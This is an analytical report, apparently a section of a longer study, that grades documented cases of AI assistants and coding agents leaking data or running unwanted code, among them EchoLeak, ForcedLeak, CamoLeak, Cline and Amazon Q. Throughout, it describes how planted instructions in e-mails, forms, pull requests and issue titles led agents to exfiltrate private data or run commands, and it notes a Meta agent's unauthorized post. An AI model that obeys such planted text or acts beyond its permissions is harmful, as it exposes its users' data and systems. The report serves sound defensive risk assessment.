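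Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak in their subtitle as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, and they call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration". They also write that disclosure and patching "prevented harm". These statements are compatible if "real-world" refers to the product, since Aim Labs took data out of a real Microsoft service in a test. An analyst who reads "weaponized" as evidence of a criminal attack would grade the case 5 instead of 3, the correct grade.

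### Six similar cases

ATLAS case AML.CS0037 is the test described earlier, in which Zenity copied the design of a McKinsey customer service agent. The table's data column lists what an attacker could have reached, which is often more than the researchers took.

| Case and product | Made public | User action needed | Data within reach | Fix | Vendor's statement on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
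| Slack AI | August 2024 | Ask Slack AI a question, then click a link | Private channels the user can read | Patch announced the day after disclosure | No evidence "at this time" of unauthorized access |
| AML.CS0037, Copilot Studio | 2025 | None | A customer file and all sales records connected to the agent | None listed in the case record | None listed; the agent was Zenity's own |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Ask Copilot about a subject in the e-mail | Mail, files and chats in the model's context | May 2025 | Not exploited; no customers affected |
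| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Ask the agent to work on a submitted form | Customer contacts, sales pipeline, internal messages | 8 September 2025 | Statement to the press doesn't address it |
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | October 2025 | Ask Copilot about a proposed code change | Private code, keys, reports of unfixed flaws | 14 August 2025 | None in the finders' account, only the fix date |
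| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | January 2026 | Click a link | Personal details, past chats, recently used files | Patched by the day of disclosure | None in Varonis's account |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Click a link | Mail, security codes, calendar, company files | Patched by the day of disclosure | None in Varonis's account |

Zenity's customer service agent is the only case in the table that needed nothing from a user, and one of the least famous. The agent watched an inbox and answered by itself, so the researchers could attack it by writing to it. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, they first got it to reply to an address of their choice and then to hand over an entire customer file and every record in the connected sales database. ATLAS marks the case as an exercise. An attack on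 an assistant like Copilot has to wait for an employee to ask a question, but an agent that handles incoming mail acts without one. An analyst should therefore treat such an agent as more exposed, even though EchoLeak is better known.

In Reprompt and SearchLeak, the outsider's text arrived inside a link. Clicking it opened Copilot with the attacker's instructions already entered as the user's request. Varonis' *Reprompt* concerns the consumer version, Copilot Personal, and states that enterprise customers were not affected. Underhill (2026) reported it on 14 January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. Reprompt counts as an enterprise case only because the same method worked on the enterprise product five months later. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the researchers say they were surprised that it did, given the additional guardrails that enterprise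 environments are supposed to have. The Next Web notes that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual phishing filters were unlikely to catch it.

SearchLeak also has conflicting CVSS scores. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim has to click, while NVD scored it 7.5 because it judged that no user action was needed. TechRadar's "10/10" matches neither score, though Microsoft did rate the flaw "critical" on a separate severity scale. Microsoft's CVSS score for SearchLeak is nearly three points lower than its score for EchoLeak, although both exploits reach an employee's mail and files through the same assistant. An analyst who used these scores as weights would rate two routes to the same loss very differently.

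#### What the researchers took

The researchers usually extracted much less data than they could have reached. In its worked example of SearchLeak, Varonis extracted the subject line of one e-mail, which contained a security code. Its longer list of data at risk, which includes salary information and acquisition plans, is a reasonable inference from what Copilot is allowed to open on a user's behalf.

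A Legit Security researcher hid instructions in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, then logged in as a different user and asked Copilot about it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* shows text about an unfixed security flaw leaving a private project, and describes a search of the victim's whole codebase for cloud access keys. Either the flaw or the keys would help a criminal carry out further break-ins.

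In the ForcedLeak attack, the security firm Noma planted instructions in a public form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Agentforce followed them when an employee later asked it about the enquiry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that CRM data could leave through a domain on Salesforce's approved list whose registration had expired, so anybody could have bought it cheaply. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce began enforcing its new rule on trusted addresses 42 days later.

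Slack AI fits least well because the attacker needed an account in the company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* explains that a person could post in a public channel and obtain data from private channels they didn't belong to. The victim had to ask Slack AI a question and then click the link in its answer (Willison, 2024). The attack is a compromise if the attacker is an invited guest or is using a stolen account, but insider misuse if the attacker is an employee.

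#### How much the seven cases prove

Seven cases, found by six different teams, leave no serious doubt that text from an outsider can make a commercial assistant or agent retrieve private data and send it out, despite defences the vendor built to prevent this. All seven get grade 3, though Reprompt's grade applies only to the consumer product.

They are much weaker evidence of which vendors are worst. Microsoft, including its subsidiary GitHub, accounts for five of the seven, and Salesforce, which owns Slack, for the other two, most likely because researchers test products that many companies use. The flaw in Amazon's assistant shows that the problem isn't limited to these two companies.

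These exploits don't show that any customer lost data, although some accounts give that impression. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes CamoLeak, in which the only known attacker was the researcher. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) labels CamoLeak an incident, with "realized or imminent harm", as with the Capsule findings. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) describes an equally harmless test as "a clear risk" of data breaches.

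### Testing "no evidence of exploitation"

The case against real thefts rests largely on what vendors have said, and for EchoLeak the wording varies a good deal from one account to another:

- Aim Labs "is not aware of any customers being impacted to date", Ravia writes in his summary.
- There is "no evidence" of malicious exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.
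- Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, SC Media reports.
- "Microsoft has confirmed that no customers were affected", Ravia writes further down the same page.
- "There was no data breach", according to the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

The first two describe what somebody knows, while the rest describe what happened. The first kind of statement supports the second only if somebody looked where a theft would have left a trace. Neither Ravia nor SC Media reports that Microsoft searched its logs, and neither specifies which logs it might have used or how far back they went.

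#### Where a theft would leave traces

| Trace | Who holds it | What an investigator would see |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text | The customer, in its mailboxes, forms, channels or code | Instructions inside otherwise ordinary content |
| The assistant's record of questions, sources and answers | The vendor, and the customer if the vendor shares it | A stranger's text among the sources for an unrelated answer |
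| The browser's request | The customer, if it logs web traffic in enough detail | A connection to a familiar domain |
| The onward request to the attacker | The vendor, if its own service passed it on | Company data on its way to an unknown server |
| The attacker's access log | The attacker | The stolen data |

The clearest trace an investigator could hope for is the onward request to the attacker's server, and in several of these cases only the vendor could have a record of it. EchoLeak used Microsoft's Teams preview service, SearchLeak used Bing, and CamoLeak used a GitHub server that fetches outside images. A customer watching its own network would have seen an employee's browser connecting to Microsoft or GitHub, which is routine traffic. In CamoLeak, the researcher also spread the data over many small image requests, so no single request would have looked like a leak.

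Sometimes the customer's equipment records even less. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a test in which a hidden instruction in an e-mail made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. The agent ran on the provider's computers and sent the data from there, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not have recorded anything. Varonis makes a similar point about Reprompt, in which most of the instructions came from the attacker's server after the first click and were hidden from tools on the user's device.

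As with ShareLeak, Microsoft's statement is more credible because Microsoft ran both Copilot and the preview service and could have found a theft if it kept the right logs. But the flaw existed for an unknown time before Aim Labs reported it and stayed open for about four months afterwards, so a search that covered only the period after the report could have missed an earlier attacker.

Neither of the two exploitation fields in EchoLeak's CVE record is independent evidence that the flaw was never used against anyone. Microsoft set the exploit field to "unproven", but in CVSS 3.1 that field concerns whether exploit code exists, and Aim Labs had a working exploit. CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. It is unlikely to have investigated Microsoft's customers in that time. Aim Labs had also already published its method, so "public proof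 of concept" would have been the more natural value.

#### Slack's statement, and the vendors that made none

Slack came closest to describing an inquiry. ArtemisKit, the website of a security-testing tool, quotes the company as saying it "launched an investigation into the scenario" and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reports that Slack had no such evidence "at this time". Slack announced its patch one day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, so public scrutiny had only just begun.

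The phrase "unauthorized access" is a bigger problem than the timing. In this attack, Slack AI opens a private channel on behalf of a user who is allowed to read it, so the access is authorized and an access log would look normal. A search for unauthorized access could find nothing even after a successful theft. Slack also described the danger as phishing, and Dark Reading notes that Slack's post didn't mention data exfiltration, which raises some doubt about whether the investigators were looking for the right thing.

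Salesforce's statement on ForcedLeak covers the patch and the company's continuing work on prompt injection, but not whether anyone exploited the flaw. A vendor may omit this because it found nothing, because it didn't look, or because its lawyers advised it to, so the omission is a reason to record "no statement". ForcedLeak allows an unusually simple check. If the registration history showed that no stranger had bought the expired domain before Salesforce secured it again, nobody could have received data there, though this wouldn't rule out other routes.

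#### How far a statement should move an estimate

Let p be the probability, before any search, that somebody used the flaw against a customer. Let d be the probability that the vendor's search would have found such an attack. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 5%, a figure chosen for illustration, a thorough search that finds nothing (d of 90%) lowers it to about 0.5%, while a poor one (d of 10%) lowers it only to 4.5%. A vendor could truthfully announce after either search that it had found no evidence of exploitation, so a reader who knows nothing about the search has to guess d.

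An analyst who can question the vendor should ask which logs it searched, what period they covered, what pattern it looked for, and whether the search found the researchers' own tests. Aim Labs' requests passed through Microsoft's preview service, so a search that could find an attacker should also have found those requests. If it didn't, the fact that it found no victims is weak evidence that there were none.

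Customers can look for planted text without the vendor's help. Infosecurity Magazine advises Agentforce users to check existing sales enquiries for unusual instructions, and customers can check old e-mails and pull requests the same way. Such text can be hard to spot. EchoLeak's e-mail, for example, read like a normal message to a colleague. The text may also be gone, since a company that deletes its mail after a year has already lost any messages that could have exploited EchoLeak before the fix.

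## Data that was stolen or exposed

In August 2025, a thief copied customer records from hundreds of companies by using access that they had given to a chat agent on their websites. The thief had stolen the agent's keys from its vendor, so there was no need to deceive the agent. Many of the companies described their losses publicly, as the hosting company Vercel did after a break-in in 2026. In contrast, EchoLeak and the similar attacks by researchers have no known victims. Two other cases involve malicious software packages. In one, thousands of stolen secrets ended up on public web pages. No victim is named in the main accounts of the other.

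### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, used it to let visitors contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). Salesloft's customers connected Drift to their other systems through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another without sharing a password. The application receives a token that it can keep using when the person is away. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep sales contacts and support tickets.

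Salesloft found that an intruder had been in its GitHub account as early as March, long before the thefts, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Over several months, the intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took customers' tokens. When CyberScoop published its report, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system.

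From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues investigated the thefts for Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), they judge that the main purpose was to collect credentials. They saw the intruder search the stolen records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. On 9 August, the intruder also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

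Cloudflare published the most detailed account from a victim. The intruder logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent part of the next few days counting records and checking how much data a user could export. On Sunday 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job. Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

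Cloudflare did not detect the theft itself. Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, three days after they had revoked the tokens. Its staff then searched the stolen ticket text and found 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send it keys, but some paste them in while describing a problem. The company replaced all 104, saw no sign of misuse, and notified customers on 2 September.

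One entry in Cloudflare's timeline suggests that the thief was already using data from one victim against another. On 9 August, three days before logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers, and it failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but thinks it could have come from another company that used Drift. An analyst should ask what else a thief could get into with a stolen record, because a support ticket containing a working key can do more harm than a list of contacts.

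#### How many victims

The usual figure for Drift comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. It shouldn't be recorded as 700 confirmed thefts. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an online list, summarizes statements from 31 named companies, or about 4% of Google's total. A few of the statements describe only possible access. At least ten of the 31 companies sell security products or services, and such companies are more likely than most to have good logs and customers who expect an explanation.

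The scope also changed during the investigation. Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A record based on the first notice and never updated would have left out the mail accounts. It helps to write down the date of each statement along with the number.

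### Vercel and Context.ai

The break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, began at another company, Context.ai. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office suite with AI agents that built documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. *Security Update* (2026), the company's statement, says the intruder probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users of its suite. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to an infection in about February with Lumma Stealer, malware that steals credentials.

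According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often contain passwords and keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked.

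Vercel's label for these variables, "non-sensitive", refers to a setting in its product. In the same bulletin, Vercel warns that the values could include database credentials and signing keys, and tells customers to replace them. An analyst who copied the label into a record would understate the loss.

Vercel confirmed the theft but has not published a count of victims. It first reported "a limited subset of customers" and later a small number of additional accounts. Its review also found signs of a different compromise in some customer accounts. Vercel believes that compromise did not begin on its systems, so those accounts don't belong in the total. The total might include Context.ai's other users, since Vercel estimates that the token theft could have affected hundreds of them across many organizations.

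Someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The asking price doesn't measure the loss, because it is what the seller hoped to get for data that may not have matched the description. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to confirm that the attacker had not tampered with Vercel's published software packages, which many other companies install. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

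The case also shows that a competent investigation can miss stolen tokens. Context.ai hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike in March, investigated, and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It learned of the theft only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied.

### The postmark-mcp add-on

Many agents connect to add-ons through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In September 2025, a developer published an MCP add-on called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It let an agent send e-mail through Postmark, a mail delivery service. Version 1.0.16 contained one new line of code, which added a hidden recipient to every message.

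Koi, a security company, found the line. Each message was sent, as the agent reported, so neither the agent nor its user had any sign of a problem. The developer removed the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already installed. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation that stole users' e-mails. Neither company names a victim.

Koi's estimate of the damage has three steps. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi supposes that 20% of them were in active use, which it turns into 300 organizations. It then supposes that each organization sent 10 to 50 messages a day:

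300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 50 = 15,000 messages a day.

Koi openly says that it is guessing. Only the number of downloads was measured, and it can't be treated as the number of organizations, because one team can download a package many times and automated scanners download packages too. If 2% of the downloads were in active use, the same calculation would give 30 organizations and 300 to 1,500 messages a day. Neither estimate is reliable enough to enter in a column of victims, which should read "unknown".

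It is also unclear how long the package was harmless before it turned malicious. Koi says it worked well through 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" first. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer went through 15 harmless versions in two days, and hardly anybody could have come to rely on the package by then. The timing affects the choice of defences, because a rule against installing brand-new packages could have stopped a two-day-old add-on but would not stop one that had behaved well for half a year.

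The case is grade 4 for now, just short of grade 5, because the loss is unconfirmed. The code clearly shows what the add-on did when someone used it, and somebody very probably did use it, but Postmark doesn't explain what its statement is based on. The company could probably settle the matter by searching its records for the hidden recipient, since the add-on sent its messages through Postmark's service. Any loss would cover only mail that agents sent through the add-on, such as password resets and invoices.

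### The Nx packages

Nx is a free tool that developers use to build and manage large collections of code. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm. Plushcap's *S1ngularity*, a summary of the Nx team's account, explains that the attacker stole the project's publishing token through a flaw in its automated build process, and that the malicious versions were available for four hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker published eight versions, each with a script that ran after a developer installed the package.

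The script searched the developer's computer for passwords, keys and tokens. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the script also used AI command-line tools already on the machine, such as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to help with the search. The malware then uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts, where anyone could download it. GitHub disabled those repositories on the morning of 27 August, after about eight hours.

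The uploaded tokens led to further losses. SC Media gives Wiz's figures for each phase:

| Dates in August 2025 | What the attackers did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 | Published secrets and files from developers' machines | More than 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files |
| 28–29 | Used leaked GitHub tokens to make private repositories public | 480 accounts, 6,700 repositories |
| 31 | Did the same to a single organization | 500 more repositories |

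The Nx case has the most reliable numbers of the four, most likely because the attackers left the stolen material in public, where outsiders could count it. The total of 7,200 private repositories is still a poor measure of harm, because some may have held unfinished hobby projects and others a company's main product.

Wiz's totals don't separate what each method found, so it is hard to tell how much the AI tools added to the theft. Wiz's later analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, uses the phrase "AI-powered malware", which could suggest that the AI did the stealing. GitGuardian (2025) more cautiously describes an attempt to use the tools to list secrets. A conventional script can search the usual places for keys, so the theft would probably have happened without the AI tools, though perhaps with fewer files taken.

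GitGuardian also notes that the malware looked for the AI tools' own configuration files and login tokens. These tokens are valuable because developers often give the tools wide permissions. The thief could therefore use an installed assistant to help with the search and also steal the assistant's own credentials.

### Exposures without an attacker

Agents can also expose data when no outsider is involved, as they did with the screenshots in PixelLeak. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta made an unauthorized post on an internal forum and exposed operational data for two hours before the company contained it. Zhang and Jiang, who cite earlier reporting, give no other details. Presumably only Meta staff could see the post, and the harm depends on what the data was and whether anyone without a right to it opened the post. An analyst can use the case to justify listing the hazard, but it has too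 little detail to support an estimate of severity.

It is also the only one of the three incidents at the start of Zhang and Jiang's paper that happened outside a test. The other two, the Slack AI attack and a calendar invitation that made Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive mail to outsiders, were researchers' demonstrations. Zhang and Jiang introduce them as demonstrations but later label each one a "real case". They also mention Samsung employees who pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT in April 2023. The code left Samsung's control, but the employees disclosed it themselves, so the incident is neither a compromise nor a failure by an agent.

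Two episodes involving Microsoft's Copilot also belong in the comparison group. Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories from a cache, and in early 2026 it drew on confidential mail. In both cases, it matters who received the material. A cached copy can reach a stranger, and closing the repository doesn't undo that, so any key in the code needs replacing. If Copilot summarizes a confidential message for an employee who could already open it, the secret hasn't reached anyone new. But a restriction the company relied on has still failed, and the next summary might go to someone who had no access.

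### The cases by route

| Case | Route | Data | Known scale | Who confirmed the loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen credentials | Support tickets, business contacts, some mail | Over 700 organizations potentially affected, 31 named | Cloudflare and other victims | 5 |
| Vercel | Stolen credentials | Customers' environment variables | No count published | Vercel | 5 |
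| postmark-mcp | Malicious component | Mail that agents sent | Unknown | No named victim | 4 |
| Nx | Malicious component | Secrets, files, private code | Over 2,000 secrets, 7,200 repositories | Wiz, from the exposed material | 5 |

None of the four thefts required manipulating a model. The Nx theft comes closest, because the malware gave instructions to AI tools and at least some of them may have carried them out. But this was not prompt injection, because the instructions came from a program running on the developer's computer with the developer's authority.

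Four cases are far too few to give a rate, and they don't show that thefts by prompt injection never happen. They were also easier to find than a theft by prompt injection would be. The thief in the Drift case left login records and export jobs in Salesforce, and several large companies could compare what they saw. A theft by EchoLeak's method would have left its best evidence in Microsoft's logs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which describes the catalogue hosted by Enkrypt AI, likewise classifies EchoLeak as "demonstrated" because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

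### Is credential theft an AI loss?

Half of the cases in the table involve stolen tokens, and a sceptic could argue that these have little to do with AI. Arcade, an agent security company, makes this argument about Vercel, writing that the failure "is not prompt injection, not a bug in an LLM". Outside applications have stored powerful, long-lived tokens on their servers for decades, and a thief who breaks into such a server can get into every account the tokens open. Arcade has a commercial interest in how companies manage agents' permissions, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

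Drift fits this description well. The thief queried Salesforce directly, without using the chat agent. If Salesloft had sold a calendar plug-in with the same permissions and stored its tokens in the same place, the thief would have got the same records.

The reply is that the agent's broad standing access set the size of the loss. Access is "standing" when it stays valid whether or not anybody is using the agent, which is why a thief could use Drift's on a Sunday. Drift offers a rough test, because one attacker used the same method on many companies and came away with very different amounts:

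- Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce account was unaffected and that the exposure was limited to one mailbox connected through Drift Email. According to the online list of victims, a few messages in it contained credentials that may still have worked.
- Dynatrace lost only business contact details, because it doesn't use the part of Salesforce that holds support tickets.
- Cloudflare does keep support tickets in Salesforce, and lost their text along with the 104 tokens.
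- Among Google Workspace customers, the thief could reach only the mailboxes that somebody had connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

The connection limited the loss, but the data people had stored within its reach mattered just as much. Dynatrace might have given Drift permissions as wide as Cloudflare's and been lucky in what it stored in Salesforce.

This evidence only partly answers the objection. It shows that broad access makes a theft worse, but that is true of any software, and an AI loss should involve something more. A useful test is whether the company would have granted the same access to a product without an AI agent. At Vercel, the answer is probably no. The employee was signing up for a suite whose agents worked across a user's applications, so granting "Allow All" made sense in a way it would not for a spreadsheet program. The answer is less clear for Drift,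 since ordinary sales software also reads customer records.

Even at Vercel, the agent's access made the break-in possible but did not alone determine the size of the loss. The token let the attacker into an employee's Google account, but the customers' secrets were in Vercel's own systems. How far the attacker got depended on weaknesses in Vercel's internal barriers and on which variables customers had marked.

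Both cases belong on a hazard list because stolen tokens are a documented way that the system the company is about to connect could go wrong. They should not be counted in a claim about how often outsiders manipulate models. Kumar and colleagues separate these two uses with a field that records whether the agent acted or was only the target, and they warn against counting weaknesses on the target's side as actions by the agent.

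Keeping the cases also improves the list itself. A customer has little influence over whether a thief breaks into its vendor, but it can decide what the vendor's token opens. Suppose that the invented freight company connects a sales agent that needs to look up one customer at a time. Two more lines would go into its STPA list:

- Hazard H-2: a credential issued for the agent lets its holder read customer records that the agent's task doesn't require [L-1].
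- Constraint C-2: the credential must open only the records that the task requires, and must expire when the task ends; if somebody exports records in bulk, the system must detect it and cut off access [H-2].

H-2 can exist before anyone tries to steal data. The freight company can check for it by reading the permissions on the consent screen, which requires no knowledge of language models.

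## Malicious code run through coding agents and add-ons

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got a second AI agent they hadn't asked for. The unwanted code ran but did little. Seven months earlier, Amazon had shipped a version of its coding assistant containing an instruction to wipe users' files, which could have done a lot of damage but failed to run. Most of the large numbers in accounts of such cases are counts of software copies, and hardly any are counts of people who lost something.

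### From a text to a software release

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, for example to install packages. Much of what it reads can come from strangers. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and anyone can publish a package or web page that an agent may consult. An assistant that only answers questions can leak what it can read if it follows a stranger's instructions, but a coding agent can also run the stranger's program.

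What the program can reach depends on where the agent runs. On a developer's laptop it can look for passwords and keys, as the Nx malware did. Some projects also run agents in automated workflows, close to the workflows that hold release credentials. These credentials are tokens that a registry such as npm accepts as proof that a new version comes from the project. An outsider who obtains one can publish their own version to developers who install or update the software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches many users through a supplier they already trust. One GitHub issue could therefore put all of a project's users at risk, whereas EchoLeak's e-mail put one employee's data at risk.

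### Cline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read and sorted each new GitHub issue. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands in it. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write an issue title that got Claude to run their code.

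The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse) with another workflow that published a nightly test version and had access to the release tokens. Code that ran in the first workflow could leave altered files in the cache for the second to load. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases.

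Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his command every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear in that view.

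The next day, somebody anonymously e-mailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens. On 17 February, somebody used an old token that still worked to publish Cline 2.3.0.

StepSecurity, which sells monitoring of software releases, flagged the release after 14 minutes, according to Likhith (2026) in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. The release was suspicious because a user account had published it by hand and it lacked the usual cryptographic proof of origin. Cline still took almost eight hours to replace it. Plate (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that Cline had already adopted a publishing method that needs no long-lived tokens, but had apparently never disabled the old one.

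Cline says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. This would have stopped the attack that Khan described, but it wouldn't protect every secret. In MITRE ATLAS case AML.CS0067, researchers got the same Claude tool for GitHub to reveal an API key in a laboratory workflow. They used its file-reading function, which worked outside the isolation that protected the shell.

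#### What the unwanted software did

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, plus a script that installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, takes requests through chat applications, and can use the terminal and files. OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. Rizwan writes that nobody's data was accessed and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The claim about data is credible, because Cline compared the two releases file by file and the script did nothing except install OpenClaw. The claim about risk is harder to accept, because few companies would want an agent with those powers on a developer's machine without knowing about it.

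Two security vendors disagree about how dangerous the Cline release was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw sets up a background service that survives restarts and gives an attacker lasting access. Plate writes that the Cline release did not install or start this service, and that users didn't need to replace their credentials. Plate is more likely to be right, because Plate's statement is about this release, while Likhith mostly describes how OpenClaw normally works. A company can check by looking for the service on affected machines. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the latest version. OpenClaw had released a fix on 30 January, according to *The OpenClaw security crisis* (Kasabji, 2026).

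The script certainly ran on some machines. SC Media reports that Microsoft saw a noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations started by Cline's script, but gives no number. Unauthorized software on a company's machine counts as a loss of control over that machine, so this part of the case gets grade 5 and low severity. None of these accounts names anyone who lost data or money.

#### Was it prompt injection?

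The token was probably taken through the issue workflow, but nobody has shown this. Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache, perhaps using a tool Khan had published. He says it is unclear whether this person was an attacker or another researcher, and whether they got in through the issue workflow, although that was "the most obvious path". Rizwan explains how an attacker could have taken the token this way but doesn't identify an issue used to do so.

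Second-hand accounts are more definite. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's statement that the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt into an issue title. The claim that a manipulated model led to the unauthorized release gets grade 4 on present evidence. Cline is still a better candidate for a loss through prompt injection than Drift, Vercel, postmark-mcp or Nx.

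### Exposure, downloads, executions and losses

LWN's headline also turns about 4,000 downloads into 4,000 compromised machines. Reports on coding agents often confuse four quantities:

- Exposed installations: copies of the software that an attacker could have reached, or that could have received a bad version.
- Downloads: the number of times a server delivered the file, which, as with postmark-mcp, is not a number of users.
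- Executions: the machines on which the unwanted code ran.
- Confirmed losses: the parties whose loss meets the standard for grade 5.

For a bad package, the last three are related by

losses = D × u × e × h,

where D is the number of downloads, u is the number of different machines per download, e is the share of those machines on which the code ran, and h is the share of those on which it caused the loss in question. A large D says little if any of the other factors is close to zero.

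In Cline's case, D is about 4,000. Plate gives a total of 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to and including the day of the attack, which comes to

418,545 ÷ 30 ÷ 3 ≈ 4,650 downloads in an average eight hours.

The often-quoted 4,000 is therefore roughly Cline's ordinary traffic, including an unknown share from build servers that fetch a fresh copy for every job. Nobody has published a value for u. The value of e was probably high, because npm normally runs such scripts during installation. The value of h is close to 1 if the loss is unwanted software and, as far as anyone knows, 0 if it is stolen data. One catalogue could therefore list the incident with thousands of victims and another with none, and both could be defensible if they named the loss.

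Khan's warning that Cline had millions of users described a larger exposure than the one that occurred. Most of the 5 million installations that Cline had celebrated were most likely of its editor extensions. Rizwan reports that Cline replaced the extension tokens correctly on 9 February and found no unauthorized versions of the extensions. If staff had made the same mistake with those tokens, the attacker could have reached far more people.

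### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. On 13 July 2025, an outsider used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. AWS released that code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. According to ATLAS, the code was meant to start a Q agent on the user's machine, with approval prompts turned off, and tell it to delete files and cloud resources.

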